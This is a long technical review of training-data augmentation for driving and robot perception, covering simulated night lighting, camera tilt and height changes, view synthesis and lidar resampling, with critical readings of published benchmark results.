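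With ray-traced light, the additional objective raised accuracy from 20.2 to 21.7 per cent, averaged over three runs. Accuracy went from 18.0 to 18.4 per cent with simple operations on the same simulated views, and from 20.9 to 21.4 per cent with simple operations on 100,000 ImageNet photographs. These two gains are within the variation between runs. Zhu and colleagues conclude that simple operations are only a limited approximation of real illumination.

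The experiment supports that conclusion indirectly. In each pair, both networks trained on varied lighting and only one had the additional objective. The results therefore suggest that the rendered lights contain structure worth learning, which the simple operations lack. They do not measure what a developer would gain by replacing darkened images with ray-traced ones. The absolute scores, 20.2 per cent against 18.0, may not be a fair measure of that gain either, because the simple-operation scores are labelled as coming from a smaller ImageNet task.

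Zhu and colleagues also tested the networks on ExDark, a set of about 12,000 real low-light photographs. Object accuracy was 28.9 per cent with the lighting objective and 28.7 per cent without it, which is no clear difference. It reached 29.9 per cent when the classifier used only the part of the output trained on scene content. These are the study's most relevant results for detection at night, and the benefit is small.

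### Generative translation and world models

A generative network can learn from photographs what night looks like, without a model of the lamps. CycleGAN, the classic method, was published in 2017 and doesn't need paired images of the same street by day and by night. One network turns day images into night images, and another turns them back. Two more networks are trained to distinguish the results from real photographs, which makes the translations more realistic. A penalty on the difference between the original image and the version translated to night and back discourages changes to the content. Since the street keeps its layout, the developer reuses the bounding boxes from the daytime images.

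Arruda, Paixão and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Car Detection Using Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation*, used a network of this type to turn daytime images into night images, then trained a car detector on them. They report that its detection performance on real night images was more than 10 per cent higher than that of a detector trained on the daytime originals. The method still needs real night photographs to train the translator, but they can be unlabelled.

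Image translation can capture the glow of lamps and the texture of noise together, but the developer has little control over either. *A-BDD* favors physical models partly because common translation methods have no setting for intensity and someone has to check that every object is preserved. The range of conditions is limited to what the night photographs contained. If few of them show pedestrians, the translator may turn a distant pedestrian into a lamp post or a patch of shadow, and the original label will then be wrong.

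Newer tools offer more control. Zhu and colleagues propose using IC-Light, a 2025 model that relights photographs, to produce realistic training data, but they have not tried it. World models, which generate video of how a scene looks and develops, can do the same for whole drives. NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Transfer1* (2025) takes a text description and the depth, edges or segmentation of an existing video, and generates a new video with the same layout in different light. NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025) applies such models to driving and reports better lane and object detection when the generated video supplements real training data. The layout inputs help keep cars and kerbs in place, but they constrain small objects less, and the van company's pedestrians are only 43 pixels high at 40 metres.

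Generated images can help even when their lighting is wrong. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboAug*, trained robots to handle household objects from 50 human demonstrations per task. They cut out the robot and the relevant objects, pasted them unchanged onto generated backgrounds, and so produced another 250 demonstrations. The objects kept the laboratory's light whatever the background showed. The tests on real robots combined new backgrounds, distracting objects and four lighting conditions:

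| Robot | No augmentation | Best earlier method | RoboAug |
|---|---|---|---|
| UR-5e | 9% | 31% | 47% |
| AgileX | 16% | 34% | 60% |
| Tian Gong 2.0 | 19% | 42% | 67% |

These success rates do not show how much of the gain applies to lighting, because all three factors changed together. Wang and colleagues also added a training objective that directs the network towards the relevant objects. On three tasks, success averaged 46 per cent with the generated images alone and 56 per cent with the objective added. They did not alter the lighting in training, which they list as unexplored.

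### Ranges that spoil the labels or the images

A wide range covers more conditions than a narrow one, but it can make labels false. Suppose a network has to report the colour of a traffic light, and that a red lamp has a hue of 0 degrees and an amber one 40. A random hue shift of up to 20 degrees either way can give some reds and some ambers the same colour under different labels. Common software states hue shifts as a fraction of a full turn, so the limit here is about 0.06. *Random Shadows and Highlights* tested colour changes of up to 0.5, which reaches every hue. The same setting would leave the labels correct for the van company's pedestrian detector.

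Darkening can do similar damage to a pedestrian detector. If the program darkens a person in a black coat until the pixels match the background, the label still contains a box. The network can then reduce its loss only by guessing from the surroundings, for example that people tend to stand near crossings, and may learn to report people who are not there. One check is to show a few hundred of the most extreme images to someone who has not seen the boxes. If that person cannot find the pedestrians, the darkening range is too wide or those labels should be removed.

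Extreme settings can also produce images that resemble no real condition. *A-BDD* includes a combined rain, fog and wet-road effect at five intensities. On real rainy scenes, neurocat's segmentation network scored 50.7 per cent before further training, 50.8 per cent after training on the mildest level and 48.4 per cent after training on the strongest. Across all 35 sets of altered images, the networks tended to score higher when the altered images were closer to real rainy ones. Distance was calculated from features that a separate image classifier extracts, and its correlation with score was −0.77. The pasted robot scenes show that realism is not strictly necessary, so this distance is more useful for choosing which augmentations to try than for deciding which ones work.

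Hammam, Sreedhar and colleagues (2024), in *Structuring a Training Strategy to Robustify Perception Models with Realistic Image Augmentations*, describe two more systematic ways to set the ranges. The developer can search over the settings, retraining the network for each candidate and keeping the settings that perform best, which is direct but takes a lot of compute. A faster way is to train a small classifier on the network's internal features to separate ordinary images from real images of the difficult condition, then choose the settings whose augmented images the classifier assigns to the difficult condition. Hammam and colleagues also vary the ratio of augmented to original images, because too many augmented images can make the network worse on ordinary ones.

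Both methods need some real images of the difficult condition. Since augmentation can supply the training images, Hammam and colleagues suggest reserving the scarce real ones for validation and testing. The van company would therefore label two sets of night images from different streets, use one to choose its brightness, noise and colour ranges, and use the other only for the final test.

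## Augmenting training images for a moved or rotated sensor

The van claim covers a camera mounted half a metre higher than the one that recorded the training images and tilted by up to two degrees. The company can compute the tilted views from its existing images and the camera's intrinsics, but to compute the higher view it also needs the distance to everything in the picture.

### Why rotating the picture is not rotating the camera

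Many training programs include a "random rotation" that turns the picture about its centre, like a painting hung crooked. It is easy to mistake this for a change in camera angle, but it imitates only roll. The general formula follows from the projection equations given earlier. In matrix form they read $p \sim KX$, where $X=(x,y,z)$ is a point in camera coordinates, $p=(u,v,1)$ is its pixel, and

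$$K=\begin{pmatrix} f & 0 & c_x\\ 0 & f & c_y\\ 0 & 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

holds the intrinsics. The sign $\sim$ means "equal up to a scale factor", which disappears on dividing by the third component. If the camera rotates about its optical centre, the point through which all its light rays pass, the same point in the world has the new coordinates $RX$. Since $X \sim K^{-1}p$, the new pixel is

$$p' \sim KRX \sim KRK^{-1}p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad H = KRK^{-1}.$$

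The distance $z$ entered only as a scale factor, so it drops out. Manzanera (2023), in *Complements on Homographies*, gives the same derivation and notes that this is why photographs taken by a rotating camera can be stitched into a panorama. The formula assumes a lens without distortion, so a program has to remove any distortion first.

If the van's camera tips up by 2 degrees, a point at the image centre moves down by $1{,}000 \times \tan 2°$, or about 35 pixels. A point 500 pixels below the centre moves down by 44 pixels, and if it is also 800 pixels to the right of the centre, it moves 15 pixels further right. Sliding the whole picture down by 35 pixels therefore approximates the change well near the centre but poorly in the corners. For roll, $R$ mixes $x$ and $y$ but leaves $z$ unchanged, so $H$ is a rotation of the picture about $(c_x, c_y)$. Training with random picture rotations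 of 10 degrees therefore covers only roll, one of the three camera angles.

The warp cannot supply pixels that the original camera never recorded. In an image 1,600 pixels wide and 1,000 high, a pitch of 2 degrees leaves an empty strip about 43 pixels high along the top or bottom, and a yaw of 2 degrees leaves one about 56 pixels wide along a side. Filling the strip with black is risky because real images have no such strip, and the network could learn to infer the camera angle from its width. Starting from a wider image and cropping it is better. In *Towards Viewpoint Robustness in Bird’s Eye View Segmentation*, Klinghoffer, Philion and colleagues (2023) changed the view in images from a 120-degree lens and then cropped them to 50 degrees, so nothing was missing at the edges.

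### Why a shifted camera needs depth

Raising the camera by $\Delta h$ moves a point down in the image by $f\,\Delta h / z$, which depends on the distance. For the van's camera, the movements near the image centre are:

| Distance to the point | Camera tips up by 2° | Camera rises by 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 35 pixels | 100 pixels |
| 10 m | 35 pixels | 50 pixels |
| 20 m | 35 pixels | 25 pixels |
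| 50 m | 35 pixels | 10 pixels |

Shifting the image down by 25 pixels would be correct for a pedestrian 20 metres away, but it would move a pedestrian at 10 metres 25 pixels too little and one at 50 metres 15 pixels too far. No rotation warp can fix this, because a near pedestrian and a distant wall can occupy neighbouring pixels that need to move by different amounts.

There is one exception. If everything in view lies on a single plane, a warp can reproduce a translation as well. With $t$ for the translation and the plane written as $n^{\top}X + d = 0$, Manzanera derives

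$$H = K\left(R - \frac{t\,n^{\top}}{d}\right)K^{-1}.$$

For a flat road and a camera that rises from 1.5 to 2.0 metres, this formula stretches everything below the horizon downwards by a third. This is correct for the road but distorts anything standing on it. For example, the feet of a pedestrian 10 metres away are 150 pixels below the horizon, and the waist, at a height of 1 metre, is 50 pixels below it. From the higher camera, both should appear 50 pixels lower. The warp moves the feet by 50 pixels but the waist by only 17, so the legs become a third longer. NVIDIA's 2016 steering network was trained on images with this kind of distortion, which a lane-following network may tolerate better than a pedestrian detector would.

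Camera height also changes how distance relates to image rows. At 30 metres, one row of pixels covers about 0.6 metres of road from a height of 1.5 metres and 0.45 metres from a height of 2.0 metres. Kuang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *CoIn3D*, argue that a network trained at a single height overfits to the change in distance per row at that height and then misjudges depth at another.

### Warping the image and correcting the labels

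To augment for rotation, the program samples random angles, computes $H$, and fills each pixel of the new image by looking up the corresponding point in the original. It then has to correct the labels. For a bounding box, it moves the four corners with $H$ and draws an upright box around them. This is accurate enough for small angles, but roll inflates the boxes. For a pedestrian 17 pixels wide and 43 high, the new box is 10 per cent larger in area after a roll of 2 degrees and 50 per cent larger after 10 degrees. If object outlines are available, it is better to warp those and then draw the boxes around them.

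Transforming the images without moving their labels corrupts the training data. A 2-degree pitch moves that pedestrian by 35 pixels, so the old box has an intersection over union of only 0.1 with the correct one.

Bird's-eye-view networks usually have three-dimensional labels in the vehicle's coordinates. When only the camera turns, these labels stay the same and the program changes the camera's extrinsics instead. Ordinary resizing and cropping also alter the camera geometry, because resizing scales the focal length and cropping shifts the image centre. *CycleBEV* (Hong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) rotates, resizes and crops images at random and adjusts the camera parameters to match.

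In *Towards Domain Generalization for Multi-view 3D Object Detection in Bird-Eye-View*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) present DG-BEV, which changes yaw, pitch and roll by fitting a warp instead of using $KRK^{-1}$. The method takes five points on the underside of each labelled 3D box, projects them into the image with the old and new poses, and finds the warp that best maps one set to the other. They describe the result as a rough conversion. The fit is necessary because their formula rotates the camera about the vehicle's origin, which also moves the camera. A camera 1.5 metres from that origin moves about 5 centimetres when it turns by 2 degrees, which shifts a point 5 metres away by about 10 pixels. All the fitted points are on the road, so the approximation is worst for taller objects. For a bracket that twists at the camera itself, the exact formula, $KRK^{-1}$, is simpler and better.

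The order of geometric and photometric augmentation affects the result. A program that simulates night should add noise after warping the image, because warping interpolates between neighbouring pixels and would average out some of the noise.

### Adding noise to the extrinsics

All of this assumes that the system knows the camera's new pose. To prepare a network for a camera that has moved unnoticed, the developer can leave the images and labels unchanged and give the network slightly wrong extrinsics during training. At each step, the program applies a small random rotation and translation to the extrinsics. Wrong extrinsics direct a bird's-eye-view network to the wrong part of the image. The network can reduce its loss by searching a wider neighbourhood or by using evidence in the image, such as the horizon or the apparent size of a car.

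In the earlier example, a pitch error of one degree turned a true distance of 30 metres into anything from 22 to 46. If the developer adds that much pitch noise in training and the image offers little other evidence of distance, the network can at best give vaguer distances, even when its extrinsics are correct. The developer should therefore base the range of the noise on measurements of how far brackets actually move in service.

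Drawing new pose noise for every frame imitates vibration, and a network that combines several frames can average out this noise. A bent bracket causes the same error in every frame, so to imitate one, the program has to draw the error once and keep it for the whole sequence.

Klinghoffer and colleagues rotated the extrinsics and the 3D labels together and left the images unchanged. The labels and extrinsics still agree, so the network never receives a false pose. This augmentation encourages the network to use the extrinsics, which it might otherwise ignore. In their simulated data, where the camera pose was the same in every image, a network called Cross View Transformers learned to ignore the extrinsics. It did use them on real recordings, which have small calibration differences.

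The choice of what to change decides which situation the data imitate:

| Situation imitated | Image | Extrinsics given to the network | 3D labels, measured from the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera moved, new pose entered | from the new pose | new | unchanged |
| Camera knocked, old pose still in use | from the new pose | old | unchanged |
| Small calibration error, familiar view | unchanged | wrong | unchanged |
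| Vehicle axes redefined, familiar view | unchanged | rotated | rotated to match |

The extrinsics should therefore be updated to match the warped image when the aim is to move the network to a new vehicle, but left unchanged when the aim is to make it tolerate a knock to the camera. The van company's detector doesn't take extrinsics as input, so it needs only the new images and correctly placed boxes.

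### New views from depth and a mesh

Novel view synthesis computes the image a camera would have taken from a position where there was no camera. Klinghoffer and colleagues use a network to estimate the depth at each pixel, then build a surface mesh from those depths and apply the photograph to it as a texture. They then move a virtual camera to the new pose and render the mesh from there.

The team trained the depth network on 250,000 images from ordinary drives. They had no images of the same moment from two heights, so they compared each frame with the ones before and after it. The program renders these neighbouring frames into the middle frame's view, and the loss measures their difference from the real image. At each pixel it counts only the smaller of the two errors, because something hidden in one neighbour is usually visible in the other. Lidar measurements provide a second check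 on the depths. The team set the sky to infinite distance and left nearby cars out of the lidar check, since the lidar sat higher than the camera and typically missed them.

The mesh is a single sheet, so at the edge of a parked car it stretches from the car to the building behind. The stretched part shows up as smeared pixels when the camera moves. NVIDIA's *Using Synthetic Data to Address Novel Viewpoints for Autonomous Vehicle Perception* reports the best image quality for changes in pitch and the worst for large changes in height. This is expected from the geometry, because simulating a change in pitch requires no depth information. The training data may also contribute, because successive frames from a car show it moving forwards and hardly ever upwards.

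Klinghoffer and colleagues replaced a quarter, half or all of the training set with the new views. Replacing the whole set gave worse results than replacing part of it, probably because the network adapted to flaws in the rendering.

### Radiance fields and Gaussian splatting

A mesh made from one photograph knows only what that photograph shows. Other methods combine many images of a scene into one model. A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a small network trained on a single scene, which takes a position and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density. To compute a pixel, the program follows a ray from the camera, queries the network at points along it, and blends the colours:

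$$C=\sum_i c_i\,\alpha_i\prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j).$$

Here $c_i$ is the colour at the $i$-th point and $\alpha_i$ is the share of light it blocks, calculated from the density. The product is the share of light that gets past everything in front of that point. Training adjusts the network until the computed pixels match the real photographs, and the developer can then compute images from other camera positions. In 2023 Klinghoffer and colleagues decided against NeRF because it worked poorly with moving traffic and needed a new network for every scene.

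3D Gaussian splatting uses the same blending formula but stores the scene as many soft, coloured ellipsoids. Each has a position, size, orientation and opacity, and a colour that can vary with viewing direction. The program projects them onto the image and blends them from front to back, which is much faster than querying a network along every ray.

Fitting the ellipsoids to a scene can still be slow. In *VR-Drive*, Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025) needed over eight hours per driving sequence on one graphics card when they prepared test images this way. They also discarded 4 of 150 sequences because the images were too poor. The nuScenes training set has 750 sequences, so preparing all of them on the same card would take more than eight months.

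Kuang and colleagues avoid the fitting. They use the labels to separate the lidar scans into background and individual objects, merge the scans of each into a mesh, assemble the meshes for each moment, and colour them from the photographs. They then turn the coloured points into ellipsoids with preset sizes and render images for random camera arrangements during training. Extra models fill in the areas the cameras could not see. The method requires lidar and labelled object tracks, which the van company does not have.

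Developers should check new views against real images taken from the new position, but few datasets allow this. Most benchmarks hold back some frames from the same drive, so they test positions between those the method was given. *MV2* (2026) uses recordings of the same traffic from several vehicles, so a method can learn from one vehicle's camera and try to reproduce another's. In its tests, methods fitted to each scene did consistently better than networks that predict the ellipsoids directly, for both small and large changes in viewpoint.

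### How VR-Drive renders views during training

Cho and colleagues accepted that loss of quality for speed in VR-Drive, a driving network that takes images from cameras around the car, detects objects, draws a map and plans a path. They added a part that predicts one ellipsoid for each pixel in a single pass. An estimated depth map gives each ellipsoid's position, and a small network predicts its size, orientation, opacity and colour. Because no scene needs separate fitting, VR-Drive can render a new view at any training step.

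For each new view, the program draws a camera pose at random, with pitch from −10 to +5 degrees, height from −0.7 to +1.0 metres and a forward shift from −0.2 to +1.0 metres. It renders all the camera views from that pose and passes them through the same image encoder as the original images. The detection and planning part then receives either the original or the rendered view, chosen at random, and is trained on the existing labels.

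A view rendered from a new camera pose has no real photograph to compare it with. When the network works on original images, the program renders views of neighbouring moments and compares them with the frames recorded then. When the network works on a new view, it predicts ellipsoids from that view and uses them to render the original camera's image, which the program can compare with the recorded one. Errors in depth tend to distort that image, but the check can't detect errors in surfaces that neither view contains.

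Two further parts deal with the differences between views. One is a memory of objects from earlier frames. Driving networks often use such a memory to keep track of cars that are briefly hidden, but here the stored objects come from a changing mixture of original and rendered views. The program updates their positions using the objects' speeds and the vehicle's own movement. The network then combines them with its current detections through attention, a weighted average in which the weights depend on how well two items match. After each frame, the program adds the most confident detections to the memory and removes the oldest entries. The network has to match a car seen from a low camera a moment ago with the same car seen from a high one now, which pushes it towards descriptions that do not depend on camera height.

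The other part is a distillation loss, which trains one set of features to match another. For each object, the network picks several 3D points in and around its box and projects them into both the original and the rendered view. It collects the image features found there and adds them up with learned weights, giving $S_i$ for the original view and $\tilde S_i$ for the rendered one. The loss is

$$L=\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}\big\|\tilde S_i-\mathrm{stopgrad}(S_i)\big\|^2 .$$

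The stop-gradient keeps $S_i$ fixed in this loss. The loss therefore only pulls the rendered view's features towards those of the original, so flaws in the rendering do not degrade the original view's features. The set $I$ includes only confident detections, which keeps smeared background out of the comparison.

Cho and colleagues report that VR-Drive plans safer paths from changed camera poses, but that its results depend on accurate camera calibration. The method therefore belongs with those that address a known change in pose. *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors* (2026) uses geometric information from a large pretrained 3D model instead of new views.

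### Robots whose cameras move with them

A robot that parks 10 centimetres from its usual spot sees a different view and has to reach differently. Its recorded arm movements are the training labels, so they have to change along with the images, as the steering commands did for NVIDIA's drifting car.

*Mobile VISTA* (Wistreich, Tian and colleagues, 2026) changes both the images and the arm movements to simulate camera shifts of up to 15 centimetres and turns of up to 5 degrees. The robots have depth cameras, so the program doesn't need to estimate distance. It first uses a 3D model of the robot to cut the robot's arms out of the image. It then turns the remaining pixels into coloured points in space and projects them into the moved camera. It also recalculates the arm movements so that the hands follow the same path through the room. A separate network fills the holes in the image, and the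 program draws the arms in their new positions. The robots did worse when only the images or only the movements were changed. They also did worse in most tasks when the arms were left in the image and treated as part of the scene.

They compared this procedure with GEN3C, a generative model that produces video for a chosen camera path. GEN3C blurred or bent objects more as the camera moved further, and took four to seven times as long. *ARGUS* (2026) describes the same weakness in view augmentation in general, and adds that many evaluations stay too close to the original viewpoint to reveal it. The choice of method can determine whether augmentation helps. In *InfiNoVA* (2026), one way of generating views recovered over half of the success that robots lost when cameras were moved, and another recovered none.

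### Re-rendering in simulation

In a simulator, the developer can place the camera anywhere. NVIDIA builds a digital copy of the test vehicle, drives it repeatedly through the same scenario, and changes the height, pitch and mounting position of the cameras between runs. The simulator produces the labels automatically. Its model includes surfaces hidden from one camera position, so the developer doesn't have to fill holes or guess depths.

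Simulated streets do not look quite like real ones. Klinghoffer and colleagues trained a network on real images, then tested it on real and simulated images from the same camera position. The overlap scores differed by 7.5 percentage points. They considered this gap acceptable for comparing camera positions, but a developer who trains on simulated images has to close it, for example by mixing in real images from the original camera.

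### Moving and resampling lidar scans

Because lidar measures distance directly, a program can use $X' = RX + t$ to compute where each point in a scan lies relative to a moved sensor. These positions are correct, but a lidar in the new position would have measured different points because its beams leave at fixed angles. For example, a beam pointing 5 degrees down meets a flat road 21 metres away when the sensor is 1.8 metres high, and 26 metres away when it is 2.3 metres high. Transforming the old points leaves that beam's ring at 21 metres instead of 26.

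Rotating a scan about the vertical axis is harmless for a lidar that spins through a full circle, because the rings stay in place. Developers often rotate the points and labelled boxes together, which varies the direction of travel but does not prepare a network for a tilted sensor. Simulating a tilted sensor requires resampling. The program merges several scans into a surface, casts rays at the moved sensor's beam angles, and records the first surface each ray hits. This also removes points hidden from the new position, but it cannot fill the empty area behind a parked lorry if no scan reached it.

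*Generating Roadside LiDAR Datasets from Vehicle-Side Datasets via Novel View Synthesis* (2026) addresses an extreme change of sensor position, converting scans from cars into those a roadside sensor would record. The synthetic scans helped detectors most when real roadside data were scarce.

An unrecorded tilt is easier to imitate, at least roughly. The system converts the points with the old extrinsics, so the whole scan appears tilted relative to the vehicle, although the objects have not moved. The program can therefore tilt the points and leave the labels unchanged. With a pitch error of 2 degrees, a pedestrian 40 metres ahead appears 1.4 metres too high or too low.

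### What to check in the augmented images

Wrong labels and wrong extrinsics are the easiest faults to find, because a developer can draw the corrected boxes on a few hundred augmented images and look at them. For 3D labels, the developer should project the boxes with the extrinsics that the network will receive. The boxes should fit the objects if the data simulates a known move, and miss them by the intended amount if it simulates an unrecorded one.

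Rendering artefacts are harder to judge by eye, since a network may pick up smears and softened edges that people overlook. If every image from a height of 2.0 metres is synthetic and every image from 1.5 metres is real, the network can learn to associate the flaws with the height. Using the same program to render some images from the original pose weakens that link. For the vans, the company could synthesise only the change in height and use the exact warp for the two degrees of tilt, which limits the artefacts to those caused by synthesising the change in height.

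Surfaces that no camera recorded are the most serious limit, because their labels are missing along with their pixels. Suppose a child 1.2 metres tall stands 10 metres ahead, behind a parked car that is 5 metres ahead and 1.45 metres high. For a car-mounted camera at 1.5 metres, the parked car hides everything below 1.4 metres at the child's distance. For a van-mounted camera at 2.0 metres, it hides only what is below 0.9 metres, so the top 30 centimetres of the child would be visible. The original image came from the car-mounted camera and shows no part of the child, so the labeller drew no box. View synthesis will fill the gap with road or wall, and the detector will learn from that image that nobody is there.

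## What training on moved cameras gains in driving and robot manipulation

Papers on view augmentation usually report large gains, but the size of a gain depends on what the augmented network is compared with. Suppose the van company trains one detector on 100,000 images from its cars, and a second on those images plus 100,000 rendered from the van's camera height. If the second finds more pedestrians from a van, the reason may be the new views or the doubled training set. In a fair comparison, both detectors have the same architecture, number of images and number of training steps, so the rendered images replace some of the originals in the second detector's training set.

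The company also needs several training runs of each detector. Training starts from random weights and takes the images in random order, so two runs of the same detector give different scores. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and a gain of 2 points could easily be luck. Averaging five runs of each detector reduces the standard deviation of the difference to about 0.6 points. The results should include scores for both the original and the moved cameras, because a detector can improve on moved cameras while getting worse on the original.

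Test streets have to differ from training streets, because overlap can inflate methods' scores and distort comparisons between them. Zheng, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *MapLightning*, trained a network that draws a map of lane dividers, crossings and kerbs from camera images. Its average precision was 77.7 on the original division of the nuScenes dataset, where 79.4 per cent of the validation area overlaps with the training area, and 35.3 on a division with 0.9 per cent overlap. Its lead over an earlier method, MapTracker, was 1.6 points on the first division and 7.8 on the second.

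### How much of the loss comes from the image

Klinghoffer and colleagues first measured the effect of moving a camera in the driving simulator CARLA, where they could change the camera pose and nothing else. They rendered 25,000 training images and 5,000 test images from each of 36 poses, and trained two bird's-eye-view networks three times per pose. At each test pose, they compared a network trained at the original pose with one trained at the test pose to isolate the drop in performance caused by the move.

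Both networks lost accuracy quickly as the camera's pitch changed. Lift-Splat-Shoot lost less accuracy than the other when the height changed, because it sums image features along vertical columns. When the yaw changed, its map was rotated by a corresponding angle. Rotating the map back reduces that error without retraining, so it is worth trying before building an augmentation for yaw.

The team then tested augmentation with the other network, Cross View Transformers. They trained it on 30,000 real images and tested it on simulated ones, because no public dataset had large enough differences in camera pose. The scores are intersection over union:

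| Change in camera pose | No augmentation | No augmentation, old extrinsics entered | Synthesised views in training | Extrinsics and labels rotated in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.170 | 0.170 | not given | 0.155 |
| Pitch −10° | 0.014 | 0.078 | 0.165 | 0.126 |
| Pitch −5° | 0.037 | 0.141 | 0.161 | 0.128 |
| Pitch +5° | 0.016 | 0.076 | 0.173 | 0.028 |
| 1.5 m along the viewing direction | 0.017 | 0.156 | 0.174 | 0.150 |
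| 0.2 m in height | 0.094 | 0.175 | 0.177 | 0.145 |
| 0.8 m in height | 0.003 | 0.170 | 0.214 | 0.132 |

This study's best-known figures are easy to misread. Its opening example gives a 17 per cent loss for a 10-degree change in pitch, but in the table above the same change removes more than nine-tenths of the score. Klinghoffer and colleagues also write that their method recovers an average of 14.7 per cent of the overlap otherwise lost, but that figure is in percentage points. Averaged over the six moved cameras, the method raises the score from 0.030 to 0.177, slightly above the nominal 0.170, so it recovers essentially all of the loss.

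The second column gives the unaugmented network's scores when it was tested on images from the moved camera but given the extrinsics from training. Its average score rose from 0.030 to 0.133, so most of the loss came from the unfamiliar extrinsics rather than the unfamiliar view. The network had seen only small calibration differences in training, and it produced nearly useless maps when the stated pitch changed by 5 or 10 degrees. Entering the old extrinsics recovers about 10 of the 14.7 points without retraining, and the synthesised views add the other 4.5.

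Entering old extrinsics is still a poor way to run a vehicle, because it reintroduces the kind of error that turned 30 metres into 46 in the earlier example. But it is a useful baseline, since without it a reader would credit view synthesis with three times the gain it adds over this simple change.

The comparison between those two columns is relevant to the van company because its detector takes no extrinsics. Synthesised views made almost no difference for a height change of 0.2 metres, raised the score from 0.170 to 0.214 at 0.8 metres, and helped most with pitch changes of +5 and −10 degrees. These scores are for maps of vehicles, so they are weak evidence about pedestrians 43 pixels high.

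The score of 0.214 is above the nominal 0.170, possibly because a higher camera makes the task easier. In CARLA, both networks also scored better when trained and tested at greater heights. A network that only matches the nominal score from a higher camera may therefore still be losing accuracy because the camera moved.

The study still fails two of the fair-comparison rules. The table gives no nominal score for the networks trained on synthesised views, so we don't know how much performance, if any, they lose on the original vehicle. Klinghoffer and colleagues also trained three networks for each pose, with different shares of the images replaced, and reported whichever scored best on the test images. This inflates the results somewhat, though probably not enough to explain a rise from 0.078 to 0.165.

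Each of those networks was trained for a single camera pose. The team also trained one network for several poses. Half of its training images were original, and a sixth each were pitched up 5 degrees, shifted 1.5 metres or raised 0.2 metres. The network scored 0.206 on the poses it had trained on and 0.178 on the others. A manufacturer with several vehicle models may therefore need only one network, but a single run on a handful of poses is weak evidence for this.

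### Planning a path from a moved camera

VR-Drive, the network that renders new views during training, also plans the car's path. Cho and colleagues measured its path error and collision rate on nuScenes. Path error is the distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took, averaged over the next one, two and three seconds. The collision rate is the percentage of planned positions at which the car would hit another road user.

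*Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors*, from April 2026, uses the same test for a method without view augmentation. It starts from an existing planner, World4Drive, and adds depth estimates and internal features from Depth Anything 3 (DA3), a large model pretrained on 3D geometry. Each cell below gives the path error in metres, then the collision rate in per cent:

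| Change in camera pose | DiffusionDrive, no view augmentation | VR-Drive | World4Drive | World4Drive with DA3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 / 0.08 | 0.60 / 0.06 | 0.48 / 0.26 | 0.49 / 0.32 |
| Pitch +5° | 0.67 / 0.11 | 0.60 / 0.06 | 0.83 / 0.48 | 0.54 / 0.30 |
| Pitch −10° | 0.96 / 0.24 | 0.70 / 0.11 | 0.64 / 0.36 | 0.69 / 0.21 |
| Height +1.0 m | 1.46 / 0.81 | 0.69 / 0.11 | 1.06 / 1.29 | 0.63 / 0.42 |
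| Height −0.7 m | 1.21 / 0.20 | 0.69 / 0.14 | 5.01 / 5.44 | 0.90 / 0.46 |
| Forward 1.0 m | 1.57 / 0.41 | 0.72 / 0.13 | 7.10 / 6.40 | 6.61 / 5.21 |

VR-Drive has the lowest collision rate in every row. World4Drive with DA3 has a slightly lower path error than VR-Drive in three of the five moved conditions, but fails almost completely when the camera moves forward. The table doesn't show whether augmentation works better than pretrained geometry, because the two methods build on different planners. VR-Drive learns from labelled objects and maps, which World4Drive mostly doesn't use. A direct comparison would require adding rendered views to World4Drive.

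The failure after a forward move has the same cause as most of the loss in Klinghoffer's experiment. World4Drive uses the extrinsics to calculate a 3D position for every pixel, which it adds to the image features. The April 2026 study retested the images from the shifted cameras but calculated those positions with the extrinsics from training. The path error fell from 6.61 to 0.51 metres, close to the 0.49 measured with unmoved cameras, so the new views themselves did little harm to the planned path. Using the training extrinsics for only the four side cameras reduced the error to 1.30 metres.

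Path error is a weak measure of perception. Cho and colleagues included AD-MLP, a planner that uses only the car's own motion and no images. Its path error is 0.29 metres in every row, lower than that of any network in the table, because a car usually keeps moving much as it was. A score that stays the same when the camera moves may therefore only mean that the system does not use the camera. AD-MLP's collision rate, 0.19 per cent, is worse than VR-Drive's but better than DiffusionDrive's, which averages about 0.35 per cent over the five moved conditions.

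#### What the rendered views contribute

VR-Drive also has a scene-reconstruction task, a mixed-view memory and extra training losses, so its lead over other planners is not all due to augmentation. Cho and colleagues removed these parts and restored them in stages. They also retrained the full system with narrower and wider ranges of random camera poses. Again, each cell gives path error and collision rate:

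| Version | Original cameras | Moved cameras, average |
|---|---|---|
| No additions | 0.63 / 0.14 | 0.91 / 0.30 |
| Learns to reconstruct the scene | 0.59 / 0.07 | 0.90 / 0.26 |
| Also plans from rendered views | 0.63 / 0.10 | 0.79 / 0.19 |
| Full VR-Drive | 0.60 / 0.06 | 0.68 / 0.11 |
| Full, narrower pose range | 0.63 / 0.07 | 0.82 / 0.13 |
| Full, wider pose range | 0.60 / 0.06 | 0.68 / 0.12 |

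Learning to reconstruct the scene helps with the original cameras but barely changes the path error with moved ones. Planning from rendered views cuts that error by 0.11 metres, and the remaining parts cut it by another 0.11. Collision rates follow a similar pattern. However, they are so low that a difference of 0.02 points may come from only a few planned positions.

The narrower range covers pitch from −5 to +2 degrees, height from −0.3 to +0.5 metres and forward shifts up to 0.5 metres, so none of the test poses falls within it. With that range, the full system reduces path error by 0.09 metres relative to the version without additions, instead of 0.23, but keeps most of the reduction in collisions. More than half of the improvement in path error therefore disappears when the test poses lie outside the training range, although Cho and colleagues describe performance as consistent across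 the ranges. Widening the range beyond the test poses barely reduced performance, so a developer who is unsure how far cameras will move should probably choose a wider range.

#### Synthetic test images and simulated drives

The images from moved cameras in both studies are synthetic. Cho and colleagues reconstructed each nuScenes test drive in 3D and rendered it from the new poses. VR-Drive trains on rendered images and the models it is compared with do not, so some of its advantage may come from training on images with smears and soft edges. The training and test images come from different rendering programs, which reduces this concern but does not remove it. A simple control would be to render the test drives from the original camera pose. If DiffusionDrive did worse on those images than on the photographs, the rendering would account for part of its drop in performance on the moved-camera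 images.

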